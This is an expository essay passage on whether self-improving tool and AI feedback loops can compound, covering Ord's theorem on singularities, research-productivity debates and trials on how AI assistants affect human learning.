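The continuous equations so far assume that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately, but real loops have a delay. Ord compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Most listeners wouldn't notice a delay that short, but a new editor or AI system can take months or years.

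Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and it turns out to decide whether infinite growth is possible even in theory. He proves that ability reaches infinity on a definite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The times of all the rounds, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together for ever, do not.

Each round adds only a finite amount, so ability cannot become infinite until infinitely many rounds have taken place. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit in a year, however much each one adds. For ability to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds must therefore get shorter, and quickly enough that their total length stays finite. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, but if they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit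 into two years.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example in 1985. His artificial researchers double the speed of the computers they run on in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in half a year. Chalmers's chip-designing machines follow the same timetable. The doubling times add up to 4 years, and the speed doubles without end, so both of Ord's conditions hold.

But suppose that nobody can build and install a new generation of chips in less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. Growth is faster than exponential for 3 years and 9 months and exponential from then on. After ten years, computers are more than 500 million times faster, but not infinitely fast. Ord thinks a minimum time like this is very likely for AI. People can rewrite the instructions around an AI model in seconds,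 but that changes only a small part of what makes the model good at research. According to Chan and colleagues, training a new model can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model they have already trained and look for ways to train faster.

Growth can be faster than exponential even if rounds never get shorter. Suppose every round takes a year, and the gain starts at 10 percent and rises by 10 percentage points each year. Ability rises from 100 to 110, 132 and about 172, and reaches about 6,700 after ten years. It eventually overtakes any exponential, but it is finite on every date. A loop with a minimum cycle time never reaches a singularity, whereas faster-than-exponential growth in a continuous equation with r above 1 always does. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the normal case, though it was treated as a curiosity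 in earlier models.

Ord writes about AI, but his theorem applies to any feedback loop with separate rounds, including one that depends on people. When people are involved, each round includes the time they need to learn the new tool. Suppose a programmer needs 18 months to build an editor and 6 months to get used to it, and each editor lets her build the next in half the time. Her rounds take 24 months, then 15, then 10.5, approaching 6 months. If each editor also makes her 10 percent better at making editors, her ability grows by about 5 percent a year at first and eventually by about 21 percent. Growth speeds up as the rounds shorten, but it settles into an ordinary exponential once learning takes up most of each round.

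She could skip versions, but if new editors appeared every month and she learned one in six, her ability would still rise only twice a year. A tool that works almost exactly like the last one, such as the same editor on a faster computer, may need hardly any learning. But the tools that most changed what people could think take more. Children still spend years learning to read and do algebra, and newcomers to Engelbart's laboratory had to learn its commands and keyset codes. Better teaching could shorten the learning time, but hardly to zero. The mathematics therefore rules out a singularity for people who have to learn each tool, but not exponential growth or a period of faster growth.

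### Exponential on which scale?

Ability has no natural scale, as length and weight do, though all of the above assumes one. Ord illustrates this with chess. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is favored ten to one. Suppose a chess program starts at 2,000 and each new version gains 400 points. On the Elo scale, this is steady progress with a feedback ratio of 1. But its odds against an opponent who stays at 2,000 grow exponentially, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000. Measured in odds, the gains are 9, then 90, then 900, and the feedback ratio is 10. Both scales describe the same games, so the claim that chess programs have improved only linearly depends on the choice of scale.

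Gains that compound on one scale can even level off on another. If a proof-checking program goes from one mistake in every 10 proofs to one in 100 and then one in 1,000, the number of proofs per mistake rises by 90 and then by 900, so f is 10. The percentage of proofs it checks correctly rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9. Those gains are 9 points and then 0.9, so f is 0.1. Ord uses a similar example to show that one measure of a system can go to infinity while another only reaches 100 percent.

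Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. If ability goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so Ord's theorem does not depend on which of the two is used. The comparison between λφ and β also holds if someone squares every score or takes its square root. For example, with φ at 1 and β at 0.6, squaring the scores halves both numbers, and the exponent r changes from 1.2 to 1.1 but stays above 1. Tadepalli estimates ratios in which the units cancel out, rather than β by itself, because the level of technology "has no natural units". Using ratios does not help if someone takes the logarithm of the scores, because that turns exponential growth into a straight line.

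The time a standard job takes is a more concrete measure of ability than points, but gains can still be counted either as hours saved per job or as jobs finished in a fixed time. If successive tools reduce a job from 100 hours to 80 and then to 64, the savings are shrinking and can never total more than 100 hours. But the number of jobs a team can finish in 1,000 hours rises from 10 to 12.5 to about 15.6, and those gains are growing. The number of jobs is the better measure for a feedback loop, because a team that can finish twice as many can put twice as much work into the next tool. The programmer limited by seven months of unaided work levels off on both measures. Anyone claiming that gains compound should say which measure they are using, and preferably why it matters to making the next tool.

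### When several loops feed each other

The examples have also treated tool-making as a single activity, but tools from one field have often helped in another, as when Napier used astronomers' tables and Kepler used Napier's idea. Such exchanges can make weak loops compound together.

Suppose that every point gained in software leads, in the next round, to 0.6 of a point in software and 0.5 of a point in chips, and that every point gained in chips leads to 0.6 in chips and 0.5 in software. By itself, each field has a feedback ratio of 0.6, so a first gain of 10 points would never add up to more than 25. But when the two fields improve each other, a first gain of 10 points in software produces 11 points in the next round, 6 in software and 5 in chips, and 12.1 in the round after that. The combined ratio is 1.1, so the gains compound.

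In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this possibility using an economic model with several research sectors. As in Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find in each sector. But research and automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive, which creates a technological loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years when all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors are automated.

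The condition is more useful than the date because, by Ord's theorem, a model can reach infinity on a definite date only if improvements feed back with less and less delay. The six years can therefore at best indicate when the model stops being realistic. The simulation also starts with software research fully automated, so that sector has no human bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. This agrees with the calculation for people with tools, where the unaided share of the work had to keep shrinking. However, Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow other work.

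Economists who use similar models also disagree about how much the loops between sectors matter. In a survey of work on AI and growth, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself, while machines that could produce everything, including more machines, would raise it dramatically. Korinek is also one of Davidson's co-authors, so the difference probably comes more from what each model includes than from any disagreement about how feedback works.

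When people use tools for thought, funding may be the weakest part of the feedback loop. In the model, higher output pays for further research. But Engelbart's funders spent a growing share of their money on applications, and the British government stopped funding Babbage. A tool can make a society richer without making anyone more willing to pay for the next one. If research gets only half the extra money assumed in the model, the economic loop is weaker, and a combined ratio of 1.1 could easily fall below 1.

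## Do new ideas get harder to find faster than tools improve?

If better tools made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a constant number of researchers could keep a field improving by the same percentage every year. Economists can test this by measuring research productivity, a field's rate of progress divided by its effective number of researchers. Computer chips are the most favourable case, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous generation.

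### How chips help to design chips

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Engineers drew the circuit by hand, and technicians cut the pattern into sheets of plastic film. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for anyone to draw that way.

Today, an engineer describes what a chip should do in a language much like a programming language. She can specify a circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers in a single line. One program turns that line into a network of several hundred logic gates, which are small groups of transistors that each do something simple, such as checking whether two signals are both on. Another program lays out the gates and the wires between them. Others simulate the finished chip to look for mistakes and check that every signal arrives on time.

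These programs run faster on better chips, so engineers can test more designs before they pay for a real one. Unlike the programmer who has to get used to each new editor, these engineers don't have to learn anything new when the same software gets faster. But software helps less with manufacturing, because smaller transistors need new materials and machines that researchers have to test physically. For example, experiments in the 1980s showed that extreme ultraviolet light could print very fine patterns, but chipmakers didn't use it in mass production until about 2019.

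### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity in chips from 1971 to 2014. (Most later models use Charles Jones's growth equation.) They measured progress by the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by a steady 35 percent a year, doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

They counted researchers by dividing the main semiconductor companies' total research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. A company that spends $100 million when such workers earn $100,000 a year has 1,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes to equipment. By this measure, doubling the number of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by almost 7 percent a year.

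They found that research productivity had also declined in most of the other areas they studied, including crop yields, medicine and individual companies. For the whole American economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. Research productivity by this measure has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

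The paper also estimates β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling of the transistor count raises the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by about 15 percent. For the whole economy, β is 3.1, so each doubling of the level of technology multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by 8.6. Both estimates assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

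These figures already include much of the help researchers got from better tools. Chip engineers in 2014 had the design software of 2014, and research productivity had still fallen. If the software had made engineers ten times as productive since 1971, finding new ideas must have become about 180 times as hard. Nobody knows how much the tools actually helped or how much harder ideas became to find. But for progress to continue at the same percentage rate without extra researchers, tools would have had to make each chip researcher 18 times as productive as they actually were.

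If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then with β at 0.2 the transistor count would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of a few million-fold. Its annual growth rate would have fallen from 35 percent to less than 9 percent. The count could still have kept rising without a ceiling, but its growth would have been slower than exponential.

The economy-wide estimate is much worse for the loop. At a constant 2 percent a year, technology doubles in 35 years. If growth starts at 2 percent but the number of researchers is fixed and β is 3.1, the first doubling takes about 120 years and the second takes more than 1,000. The estimates for chips and the economy differ partly because chips improved much faster. Chip research lost more productivity each year but less per doubling, since chips doubled more than twenty times while the economy's technology doubled only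 once or twice.

### Are economists counting the right things?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most thorough criticism of these results in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They first object that Bloom and his co-authors count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, chip researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. The same data on transistors and researchers can therefore show productivity falling sharply or rising enormously, depending on how an idea is defined.

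The paper also changes its definition for medicine, where it counts years of life saved instead of percentage gains. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing a definition to match each field's past progress makes the result depend entirely on the number of researchers. If progress is steady by definition and the number of researchers rises, productivity has to fall.

In their reply, which the critics published with their essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They say this is why they focus on exponential growth, and that their evidence shows it is getting harder to achieve. They argue that if a field needs exponentially more research to make linear progress, exponential progress must be harder still. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. It may not be the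 right benchmark for judging the benefits of research, but it is appropriate for judging whether gains compound, because that is a claim about percentage growth.

Counting researchers is difficult too. Guzey and colleagues show how the factor of 18 could disappear in four steps:

- Large chip companies also do research on other things. Counting only their semiconductor research reduces the factor from 18 to 8, as Bloom and his co-authors report themselves.
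- Some semiconductor research is for products such as solar cells and sensors. If this halves the relevant share, the factor is 4.
- The most talented engineers may have moved to software companies. If the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, the factor is 1.
- The companies have grown older and more bureaucratic. If this makes research twice as hard, chip ideas have actually become twice as easy to find.

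Only the first step rests on a measurement of the chip industry. The critics offer the rest as a hypothetical exercise, and they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed has stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors also doubt that the same number of researchers, at constant quality, worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005. They argue that dividing by wages allows for changes in talent, since less able researchers earn less. This adjustment is probably too small. For example, Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average man with a four-year degree.

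If the true factor is 8, then β for chips is about 0.14 instead of 0.2, and the conclusion is the same. The estimate for the whole economy is much less certain, because total factor productivity is a poor measure of invention. American total factor productivity fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure also misses improvements in quality that people don't pay for. When readers moved from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to Wikipedia, they got far more articles for free, but the statistics recorded the lost sales. The true β for the economy could therefore be well below 3.1, though it would have to fall to zero before a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth.

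Old fields may also slow down while people keep opening new ones. Bloom accepted this in an interview and said the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for the slowdown. Thinking tools have followed this pattern. Printers made little progress with the press for three hundred years, but electronic computers later began a new run of rapid improvement. Bloom and his co-authors study the whole economy partly to allow for new fields, which makes the weakness of the economy-wide measure more serious.

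Research productivity could also fall for reasons other than a shortage of good ideas. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* warns against blaming the decline on ideas before ruling out other causes, and Guzey and colleagues suspect that scientific institutions are partly responsible. If so, the decline isn't inevitable, and reforming how governments fund research might do more for progress than better software. But a loop of improving tools still slows down if its users spend more and more of their time on grant applications, unless new tools reduce that time.

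### The burden of knowledge

In "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that one reason research gets harder is that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising in a narrower field. If they specialise, they need to work in larger teams, because no single member knows enough.

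To test this, he matched inventors on American patents to their dates of birth. Their age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, the number of inventors per patent was rising by roughly 15 percent per decade, and inventors were becoming less likely to move between fields. All three trends fit the theory, but each could have other causes. For example, companies might have started giving patent credit to more people, and young engineers might have spent longer in education because employers wanted degrees. The differences between fields are stronger evidence for the theory, as teams were larger in fields where a patent drew on a larger body of earlier work.

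This burden directly affects the feedback loop because each round includes time spent learning. A better tool can lengthen the next round if it gives toolmakers more to learn. Napier could learn most of the mathematics he needed for logarithms from a few books, but an engineer who wants to improve chip-design software today has to understand both the software and the chips.

Larger teams are also harder to coordinate. Stanford's business school describes research by Miton and Jackson on how mental load limits what a technology can become. One of their examples is the Jacquard loom of the early nineteenth century, which stored a pattern on punched cards so that the weaver did not have to memorise it. The cards divided the thinking among the pattern's designers, the card cutters and the weaver. Dividing the work this way lets a group make something too complicated for one person, but the members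 then have to coordinate, and many companies now buy more software just to track who is doing what.

Tools for thought can also reduce the burden. In the 1670s, only a handful of people in Europe could do calculus. Many seventeen-year-olds now learn it at school, largely because Leibniz's notation turned much of it into rules that students can apply without following the original arguments. People who know the general result can also skip the special cases. Astronomy students no longer have to master the dozens of circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' positions.

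Teaching software can shorten training more directly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for a Digital Tutor that trained navy technicians using the methods of expert human tutors. In an evaluation published in 2012, sailors who had spent 16 weeks with it did better at fixing computer networks than technicians with an average of about nine years' experience. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the programme was expensive to develop. It also taught a skill whose problems and answers were already known, whereas a researcher at the edge of a field has to learn things that nobody has yet organised into a course.

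A tool that cut a year from every inventor's training would undo about 17 years of the trend Jones found. After that, the age at first invention would rise past its old level unless training were shortened again. So teaching has to keep improving just to hold learning time steady, and each further year is harder to save as less training remains. Tools have probably slowed the growth of the burden without stopping it, since inventors' ages kept rising through decades when computers, databases and search tools improved quickly.

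### Didn't growth speed up for thousands of years?

Progress has sped up at times, which may seem odd if ideas have always become harder to find. Michael Kremer's "Population Growth and Technological Change" (1993) studies the feedback between population and ideas from one million BC to 1990. In the estimates he used, the world's population grew by about 0.04 percent a year in the first thousand years AD, 0.6 percent in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the 1960s. Over most of this history, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive.

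Kremer also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated groups of people who had similar technology. If larger populations invent more, the largest regions should have been ahead when Europeans reached the others after 1500. The combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out thousands of years earlier. This order matches Kremer's prediction, but there are only five cases, and they also differ in climate, crops and animals, so it could have other explanations.

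Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its governance, questioned the main evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) because population figures for most of human history are little more than guesses. Most of the world had no censuses, so historians often estimate an ancient population by assuming how many people a region's farming could support. This makes it hard to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly over thousands of years or stayed fairly steady between a few separate jumps, such as the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The difference matters because a self-reinforcing loop should produce smooth acceleration, while jumps could have particular causes that may not recur.

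Garfinkel does not dispute that growth was much faster in 1960 than in 1000. It is unclear whether a single feedback loop explains the increase. Even if one does, that loop runs through population, and extra people help research in ways that better tools usually do not. A faster editor sped up only the three months of typing in the programmer's ten-month project, while nine equally skilled colleagues could help with all ten months. They would get in each other's way, but they could try several designs at once, and any of them might have an idea she would never have had.

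More people therefore relieve the bottlenecks that a tool leaves in place. But a society has to raise and train each new person from the beginning, while it can copy a program for almost nothing. An AI system that did the whole job would be as broadly capable as a colleague and as cheap to copy as a program, which is why models of AI research can behave like Kremer's model of population.

For people, that part of the loop has broken as birth rates have fallen, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. The number of researchers can keep growing for a time as more countries become rich enough to train scientists and a larger share of people go into research. China alone has added a great many researchers since the 1990s. But that share can't rise forever, so progress will eventually have to depend more on better tools and less on adding people. The chip data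 suggest that better tools have not been enough on their own so far.

### Does thinking run out of things to improve?

Another argument for levelling off is that thinking produces little by itself. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people or computers can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs hands, machines or people in the same room. Most products need both. A school, for example, needs lesson materials, a classroom and a teacher who can keep order. If AI kept improving only the materials, pupils would eventually hardly learn any faster.

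Suppose output is 2/(1/P + 1/I), where P is physical production and I is intelligence, and both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33. Ten times as much intelligence raises it to 1.82, and no amount can raise it past 2 unless physical production grows too. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. It resembles Amdahl's law, with physical work as the slow step.

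The result depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical work. Kording and Marinescu borrow a figure from studies of how easily manufacturers replace workers with equipment, rather than measuring it for the two sectors. With that figure, the gains level off. If intelligence is a good substitute for physical work, output can keep growing as AI improves, even when physical production stays fixed. They present their model partly to show that economists and AI researchers disagree about how easily one can replace the other.

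Thinking tools have often replaced physical work. Triangulation let surveyors calculate distances across a valley instead of measuring them with chains, and simulation lets chip engineers test a circuit without building it. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology may keep turning physical tasks into intellectual ones. They also treat intelligence as an input to production, not as a source of better technology in general, so their basic model leaves out people using better thinking tools to invent better machines. Thinking has most often raised physical production through such inventions.

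For tool-making, saturation is therefore a strong argument in some fields and a weak one in others. A mathematician who invents a notation needs paper and a few willing readers, and a programmer who writes an editor needs a computer and people to try it. A chipmaker needs a factory that takes years to build, and medical researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover. Tools for mathematics and programming could keep improving long after factories have become the limit in chipmaking, although programmers would then have to manage without faster chips.

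### Or do people run out first?

Fernando Borretti's essay *Human Bottlenecks* makes a more personal version of the argument. He argues that people who expect software to transform their lives are usually disappointed because most of them have no serious use for it. For example, people who want an AI program to write flashcards for them have usually never used flashcards. He is especially critical of people who build elaborate collections of linked notes, which in his experience tend to be about how to take notes.

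His other explanation is that most people are limited by mental factors that software can't change, including motivation, intelligence, knowledge and executive function, which is the ability to plan, start and finish tasks. He has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and says that lists, calendars and timers got him to "kind of functional" but no further. Medication helped him much more. He expects an AI assistant to have the same limit as a calendar, because it would mostly remind people to do what they already know they should do.

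This is one man's experience, but a trial offers some relevant evidence. In 2010, Steven Safren and colleagues reported on 86 adults who were taking medication for ADHD and still had symptoms. They randomly assigned the participants to relaxation training or to therapy that taught them, among other things, to keep a calendar and a task list and to break large jobs into steps. The therapy group improved more. So external aids can add something even after medication has helped with the internal problem, at least when a therapist teaches people to use them and checks that they do. The trial does support Borretti on one point, because these people could already have bought a calendar before the trial and they still had symptoms.

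His argument about intelligence is weaker. He doubts that AI could give someone 30 more points of effective IQ unless it did all the thinking. But decimal numerals made Napier's table of logarithms possible without raising Napier's IQ. A tool can do the step a person finds hardest and leave the rest to her. His argument about knowledge is better. Because Claude Shannon already knew Boolean algebra, then an obscure branch of mathematics, he saw that electrical switches could carry out logic. Someone who had never heard of Boolean algebra would not have known to look it up.

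Even if Borretti is right about most people, the feedback loop does not depend on them. Engelbart chose programmers because they had hard problems of their own and good reason to want better tools, and a few thousand such people can build software for everyone else. Low motivation among ordinary users limits how much society gains from a new tool much more than it limits how quickly specialists can make the next one. Specialists are still limited by the time it takes to learn their field and the number of hours in a day. Borretti concludes that educated and motivated people will gain the most from AI, which would make education more valuable.

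## Do AI assistants leave people with more skill and more varied ideas?

An AI assistant can help a future toolmaker learn by explaining what she doesn't understand, or it can stop her from learning by doing the work she would have learned from. Her output with the assistant doesn't show whether she has learned, so researchers take the assistant away and test her.

### What people can do without the assistant

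The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), took place in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups. One practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat program running GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. After practising, the students took an exam without any help.

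During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor 127 percent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (Gao, 2025) points out that GPT Base got about half of the problems wrong, and that its mistakes lowered students' practice scores but not their exam scores. Students who had worked through the answers would have caught some of the mistakes or been misled by them in the exam, so many were probably just copying.

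GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students with textbooks, despite doing more than twice as well in practice. Unlike GPT Base, it also had the correct solution to every problem, so we can't tell from the trial whether the hints or the accuracy prevented the harm.

Professional programmers are closer to the people who make tools for thought. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before, for writing programs that do several things at once. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67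 percent for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or repair their code, and the average score was below 40 percent for every pattern of use in this group. Another twelve asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. These were the most successful users, but their average of about 69 percent was almost the same as that of the people who had no assistant. They also chose how to use it, so they may have scored higher than the first group because they were more curious or more able to begin with.

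The quiz came minutes after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, which is a poor way to learn. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer assistants can write and test long programs with few questions from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from those. The result is somewhat easier to trust because it is unwelcome for a company that sells coding assistants.

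The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this problem, in which a beginner never becomes good, from deskilling, in which an expert gets worse. The most cited evidence of deskilling is a 2025 study of four Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. The clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

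*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) overstates the evidence by describing this as a measured harm of relying on AI. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the doctors' detection rate was also lower with the software on (25.3 percent) than before it arrived. Either the software lowered detection even while it was running, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. The six-point drop is large, and lost skill may explain part of it, but the study can't show how much.

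### Do the newer and longer trials agree?

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but without it they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, puts the loss in performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. People who had asked for solutions lost the most. The review also describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest.

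In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it under supervision, with or without an ordinary AI assistant. The students who used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and most of that advantage remained a week later. An earlier draft of the paper attributes the gain partly to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

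Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In the Turkish classrooms, students learned by solving problems, so an assistant that solved the problems for them took away the practice they needed. The undergraduates needed to understand a new subject, and writing sentences partly distracted them from that. But even in this trial, Fan notes, the students who gained were mainly those who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their advantage when they had to work without it.

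When people use AI in a project may matter too. In April 2026, professors at the University of Minnesota reported on law students who had used AI early in a project to combine legal sources on an unfamiliar subject. The professors were testing whether this would harm the students' later reasoning, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The students did better than the comparison group on the next task, where AI wasn't allowed. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the comparison group could use it only for a final edit. In that edit, students improved weak memos but made strong ones worse.

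People with some expertise may be better at keeping what they gain from AI. David Autor and colleagues studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months. Outside raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI, according to the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that AI raised its quality by about a third of a standard deviation and helped junior lawyers most. But on a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it were 0.45 standard deviations ahead of the control group. Juniors who had used it were no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

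Trials lasting a full term are still rare. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc), a teacher describes a semester-long comparison in which students with AI attended and participated more but did no better on supervised exams. The comparison had only 57 students, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Records from online platforms cover much longer periods but are harder to interpret. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a mathematics platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their results on those topics got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones, as one would expect if they were handing the work to ChatGPT.

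Yao followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick repairs. Users who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6 percent of the average gain. He found no clear loss among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to help them practise, not to replace practice. That is plausible, but good programmers also solve problems on the first attempt, so his measure may reflect skill as well as AI use.

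### Learning from a better player

For years, board game players have had access to programs that play better than any human. A program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and strong programs soon became free to download. Tournaments ban them during play, so tournament games show how well people play without help.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Players' moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that no one had made before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared the moves of 1,242 professionals before and after a strong program became publicly available in 2017. They also found that play improved,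 mostly early in the game, and that younger players improved more.

Both studies used a program to judge play, so a player who memorised the openings programs usually play would score well without understanding them. This is a serious limitation for the early moves. But copying is less of a worry here than in mathematics homework, because a player has to remember the moves, use them against a real opponent and respond to that opponent's replies.

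Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that a machine, AlphaZero, had discovered. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that no human player knows. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside its network that corresponded to recurring ideas, such as a kind of long-term plan. They kept the ideas that appeared in AlphaZero's games but were unusual in human games, and that a weaker program could learn from examples. Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to choose the best move in positions illustrating these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so practice or luck could explain some of the improvement. Still, of the research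 on this question, this study comes closest to showing people learning a new way of thinking from a machine, and not just a new answer.

Weaker players can benefit too, but not automatically. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with early chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. The gains went mostly to lower-rated players, who might not otherwise have had an opponent to train with. Gao describes a more recent study of online chess by Riedl and Bogert, in which players learned from a program's feedback after losing but not after winning. Stronger players asked for feedback after losses more often than weaker players did, so the program widened the gap between them.

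Outside games, the best results also come from assistants that act as coaches. Fan describes a 2026 trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures, one of the largest effects in this research. In a call centre study that Yao cites, when the AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

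### Practice, feedback and a reason to learn

In Go and chess, players make their own move first, then find out what was wrong with it, and they know they will soon have to play without help. The students with GPT Base often skipped the attempt, so the program had nothing to correct. They did have an exam coming, but asking for the answers was the quickest way to finish the practice problems.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested the importance of practice by deducting points for help. They asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using a set of clues. For part of the experiment, some people could click a button that revealed where one object belonged but took away a fraction of a point. The button stood in for AI and was always right. Between the first and last tests, both taken without help, people who never had the button improved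 by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute. Those who had it improved by 1.66 when the deduction was larger and by 1.32 when it was smaller. The difference between the group without the button and the group with the smaller deduction passed only a weak statistical test. A clearer pattern was that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once this was taken into account, how often they asked made no clear difference.

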